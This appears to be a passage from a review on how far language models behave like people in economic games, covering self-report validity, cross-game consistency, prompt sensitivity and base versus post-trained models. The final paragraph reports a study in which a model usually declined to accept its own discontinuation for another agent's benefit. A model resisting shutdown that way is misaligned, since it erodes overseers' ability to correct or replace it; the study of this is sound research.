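The average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this. For guardedness, a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about 0.78 despite that noise, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports agreed with ratings most on verbosity, but self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to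 the number of words in a model's replies (r = 0.12).

People agreed only weakly about individual replies. Averaging the ratings by model made them more reliable for four of the five factors, because each model's score was then based on a median of 37 ratings. The average correlation between people's and judge models' ratings at the model level was 0.51. They broadly agreed on which models are more cautious or more opinionated, but this does not show that a judge model can replace a person when rating a single reply.

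Checking the questionnaire only against judge models would have been misleading. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several that could have turned up, so the result needs to be replicated.

These results count against one version of the defender's reply. The models seem to have stable behavioural differences, since people and judges both notice them, and they have stable self-descriptions, but the two are mostly unrelated, even when the questions are about chatbots. The rating format may be one reason, since multiple-choice scenarios covering the same kinds of behaviour ranked the models in an unrelated order (r = −0.07). With 25 models, the margins of error for each factor are also wide. The study has no human comparison, and its average of 0.09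 is not far below the 0.20 that broad traits seldom exceed in people.

### Consistency between games

Behaviour can be coherent even if self-descriptions are wrong, and economic games allow a test that needs no questionnaire. In their follow-up to the Turing test for choices, Xie and colleagues had five chatbots from mid-2024 play the same games, 50 times each. They used a general version of the earlier formula,

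U = [b × own payoff^r + (1 − b) × partner's payoff^r]^(1/r).

They repeated the earlier calculation of how far choices fall short of the best result at each value of b, separately for each game. If a chatbot had the same preferences in every game, these curves should look alike. The inconsistency score measures how far apart they are:

| | r = 1 | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.114 | 0.122 |
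| Mistral Large 2 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.133 |

The choice of formula changes how Gemini 1.5 Pro compares with humans. The model often split the money equally in the dictator game but offered $90 to $99 of the $100 in many runs of the ultimatum game. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, every accepted split of the $100 is equally good. With r = ½, an equal split is worth 50 and a split of $5 and $95 only about 36. Gemini's score is therefore close to the human one in the first column and the worst in the second.

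The human score is also a loose benchmark, because it pools many players and doesn't measure whether any one person is consistent. Individual people may not be very consistent either. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, most of what was stable in a person's answers was specific to each question rather than shared across questions.

A low score can also come from a habit that has nothing to do with other people. Mistral Large 2, the most consistent chatbot, mostly offered $50 of $100, invested $50 of $100 and contributed half its money to the public good. It also usually opened 50 of the 100 boxes in the bomb risk game, where no other player is affected. Opening 50 boxes earns the most on average, so this could be good play, but a model that picked the middle of every range would do the same. A dictator game in which the recipient already has $40 would help distinguish a habit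 of picking the middle from a preference for equal outcomes. A model that picks the middle would still give $50 of the $100, while one that equalizes outcomes would give $30.

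## How prompts and training change the comparison

A statement such as "this model gives half" is incomplete without the prompt, sampling setting and model version, because changing any of these can change the preference that a researcher infers. For example, a new role in the prompt changed models' apparent guilt. People respond to wording too. Many more of them were altruistic when the dictator game used the verb "steal" instead of "boost", so sensitivity to wording is not a sign that a model is unlike people. It becomes a problem when a model reacts to details that would mean little to a person, or when a researcher picks the wording that makes the model look most human.

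### Small changes to the prompt

Bin Tareaf changed one feature of each game at a time. Changes that only rearranged the same information, such as presenting a persona as a table or listing the two actions in the opposite order, altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or set-up, such as a selfish persona, moral language or a larger group, altered behaviour in 56 of 111. People would probably respond to many of those content and set-up changes too. But swapping the order of the two actions reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The payoffs stayed the same, so the weight the model put on other people's payoffs could not explain the difference.

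Chatbots also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight system prompts affect eight models in the dictator game. The prompts included long ones from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. Each model received ten neutral wordings of the game, ten times each, which gave up to 100 answers per model for each system prompt.

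Most models tended to split the money equally. Replacing one short system prompt with another usually made little difference, but DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

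Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts without giving averages, so their size is hard to compare with that of shifts in people. Each model also converted its own written answers into amounts, and errors at that step could explain some of the erratic results. Still, a researcher who sends a model a bare prompt and a customer who uses the same model in a chatbot may see different levels of generosity.

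### Do personas work as traits do in people?

If a persona prompt works, a trait should change a model's giving in the same way as it changes people's. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi 3 families. Each run of the dictator game randomized the persona (including age, gender, education, income and one of 16 personality types), the temperature and the version of the game. The recipient could be a friend, a stranger or a stranger the dictator would later meet, the amount ranged from $10 to $100, and some versions let the dictator take money. Ma used regressions to estimate how each factor affected giving and compared the directions of these effects with those in human studies.

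Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors, the most of any model, and GPT-4o matched it on two. If every factor had a clear effect in a random direction, a model would match at least 10 of the 14 about 9% of the time, so the best of about ten models could do this by luck. But luck is a less likely explanation here because many effects were not clear.

Changes to the situation affected the models more consistently than changes to the persona. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and most gave less when they could take money, as people do. When the persona had a higher income, the Gemma and Llama models gave more but the Phi and Qwen models gave less. None of the personality traits had a significant effect on GPT-4o. Ma suggests that training against stereotypes may make models less responsive to demographic details. That would be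 a drawback when simulating a population, but it would often be an advantage in an assistant.

A match in direction is also a low standard. If a trait raised people's giving by one percentage point and a model's by 30, Ma would count this as a match. The results include only runs in which the model calculated the payoffs correctly, which was 96% of runs for Llama 3.1 70B but 5% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Assigning personas did not produce a human-like spread of gifts either. Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half, as people's do, but varied much less around those amounts.

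### Choosing the prompt that fits best

A researcher who tries many prompts and reports only the closest match will make a model look more human than it is. As in the earlier example, a model whose cooperation rate is random has a 10% chance of coming within five percentage points of the human rate with one prompt. With 20 prompts whose results are independent, the chance of at least one match that close is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In a new game, the prompt that matched best would again have only a 10% chance.

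Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much results can vary with the researcher's choices. In the human data, 85 people had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two scores was 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and question layout, and got correlations ranging from −0.40 to 0.78.

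The closest result was a correlation of 0.24, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1. With everything else unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could justify choosing any of these temperatures in advance, and each would support a different conclusion.

Cummins also split the people in half many times and checked whether the simulations came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. On average, only 45% of the combinations came closer, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who picked a combination after seeing the results could therefore almost always report a simulation that came closer than real people did.

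A held-out test prevents this by using one set of human data to choose the prompt and another to evaluate it. When Cummins chose the best combination on half of the 85 people, its correlation was within 0.003 of the human one. On the other half, the gap was 0.38. Part of that gap is due to noise in such small groups.

A second study, with 500 people from an American election survey, gave a better result. It measured how well 66 combinations reproduced the pattern of relationships among 11 survey items. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The combination that did best on half of the people had a correlation of 0.88 for that half and 0.80 for the other half.

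The winning configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full personal details. In the first study, similar settings had done worse than most at reproducing the relationship between the two questionnaires. Testing a prompt on held-out people guards against fitting the quirks of one sample, but only new questions or games can show whether the prompt works more widely. The held-out data also lose their value if researchers keep using them to choose prompts. Cummins recommends choosing the measure of success beforehand and reporting results for all reasonable settings. Both studies used surveys, so the problem may be larger or smaller in economic games.

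### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training may make a model worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's session from the instructions to the last response. The experiments include economic games, but also tasks on language, reasoning, memory and gambling.

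For each response, a model reads the transcript up to that point and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(responseᵢ | transcript so far)

Lower scores are better. If a person defects and the model gave defection a probability of 80%, that response adds 0.22 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so the measure heavily penalises a model that is confident and wrong. It uses the model's probabilities directly, so there is no need to sample answers or choose a temperature.

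Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model did better in almost every case. They report the gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

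These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 is small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time. The paper's title is accurate about the direction of the effect, but other factors must explain most of how human-like a model's predictions are.

The prompt format does not explain the gap, and overconfidence cannot fully explain it. The researchers used plain transcripts, which might seem unfair to chatbots, but the post-trained models did even worse with their usual chat format. Post-trained models might choose the right answer with too much confidence, but in tasks with a fixed set of options, they were also less accurate at predicting which option people chose.

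The gap is larger in newer models. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap could have widened without the post-trained models getting worse at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues put personal details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results before the transcript, but these barely helped (d from −0.02 to 0.02). This held even in experiments on development, where age affects behaviour. But the transcript already contained the person's earlier responses, which may reveal more than a list of traits. Personal details could be more useful when a model doesn't have those responses.

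Further training can also make a model more human-like. Extra training on people's responses in experiments improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether a model gets further training at all. However, Centaur did little better than ordinary Llama on the reworded moral scenarios.

### A reversal between long and short games

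*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. Participants bargained over money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or played ten rounds of a two-player matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma. They played against language models but did not know this for certain.

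The researchers divided the probability that a model gave to one answer, such as "accept", by the total probability of all the allowed answers. They correlated these predictions with people's choices and counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They did the same for one-shot matrix games and choices between lotteries, using the share of people who chose each option.

| Task | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
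|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were ahead in 213 of the 235 comparisons (91%) in games with several rounds. This count excludes pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the allowed answers or neither reached a correlation of 0.3. With every pair included, base models were ahead in 380 of 480 comparisons (79%). The p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ overstates the certainty because the pairs are not independent. For example, 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models.

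Some of the differences were large, which a count of wins doesn't show. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people rejected the offer than when they accepted it. Base models still did clearly better when both versions received identical prompts.

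The reversal also appeared within the longer games. In the first round, post-trained models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

This seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-trained models did worse than base models in every type of task, including gambling and economic games. The transcripts in Psych-201 may explain the difference, because they show a person's earlier choices even when each game lasts only one round. In both studies, base models did better when they had a record of previous behaviour.

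### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model what people approve of rather than what they do. Human raters reward fair and cooperative answers, but people in long games also bluff and retaliate. A model that expects people to be fair and cooperative would then predict them well in simple situations and badly after a dispute has begun.

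The reversal supports part of this argument. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, they should also have done worse in one-shot games. In those games, the post-trained models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28, on average). People's own choices correlated with it at 0.62.

But the equilibrium is not a measure of approval. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, whereas people who value cooperation would presumably approve of cooperating. The word "normative" in the paper's title can refer to either what a self-interested player should do or what others would consider good. Researchers could test the explanation by asking one group of people what they approve of and another what they would do, then checking which answers the post-trained models' predictions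 resemble.

Base models might also have an advantage because they are trained to continue documents, including records of repeated behaviour. That would explain, without reference to approval, why they improve after the first round. Testing the models on a record of a player following an arbitrary rule with no moral meaning could help separate the explanations. If base models still had a large lead, approval would not be needed to explain it.

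The approval explanation also fits poorly with how some post-trained models play. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven base models and two later training stages of each, all with at most about 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, both later stages cooperated less on average than the base models in all six two-choice games. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from about 54% for base models to 14% after training on example answers and 10% after further training on preferences or rewards.

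The base models' cooperation rate in that game stayed near 54% whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance, so this doesn't show that they were kinder. The result still counts against the idea that post-training generally makes models behave in the cooperative way that people approve of. Showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models after the first stage of post-training and 11 points after the second. Models from the later stages may have been better at following incentives, or quicker to stop cooperating after a defection.

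### Playing a game and predicting a player

Liu and colleagues measured how models play, while Shapira and colleagues measured how well models predict people. A model's own play can differ greatly from its predictions of how people play. GPT-4, for example, always gave half in the dictator game but predicted that some people would give nothing.

Ma had models either act as a person with certain traits or predict what such a person would do. GPT-4o matched the human direction on two of the 14 factors when acting and four when predicting, while Llama 3.1 405B matched ten on both tasks. Asking for a prediction therefore helped GPT-4o a little, but it still did not match the human direction on most factors.

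The distinction between choice and prediction is less clear for base models, because they have no separate role as an assistant. When a transcript reaches a player's choice, a base model estimates what comes next, and a researcher can treat the result as either a choice or a prediction. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the prompt normally put the model in the participant's position. When the researchers instead asked models to predict the participant's decision, base models were still ahead in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation, so the wording of the task does not explain their lead.

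Which model to use therefore depends on the purpose. A researcher forecasting how people will bargain should try a base model, or one trained on human choices. Someone who wants to know how an assistant will divide money has to test that assistant with the system prompt it will use, even if its base model predicts human behavior better.

### Coverage of the newest models

Neither large comparison of base and post-trained models includes the leading commercial models of late 2026. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on those models because their developers do not release the base versions. The gap between base and post-trained models grew with each Qwen generation, and Shapira and colleagues found a larger base-model advantage in larger models, but we can only guess whether either trend extends to the leading commercial models. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*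 (2025) recommends tracking results across model versions, which is easier with open models.

Among direct comparisons with people that include economic games, *BehaviorBench* comes closest to testing the flagship models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither is a flagship of that period. Other new studies use much older models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in a game about sharing 30 cents. People's median gift was 15 cents to one kind of recipient and nothing to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's medians matched people's, but its gift to each kind of recipient was identical in every run. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents to both kinds.

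*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tests recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but in situations that people do not face. In one, a model can accept its own discontinuation so that another agent receives 10,000 extra credits, a choice for which no dictator game with people provides a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted less than half the time, but much more often when the other agent was its own continuation or had different weights and similar capabilities.
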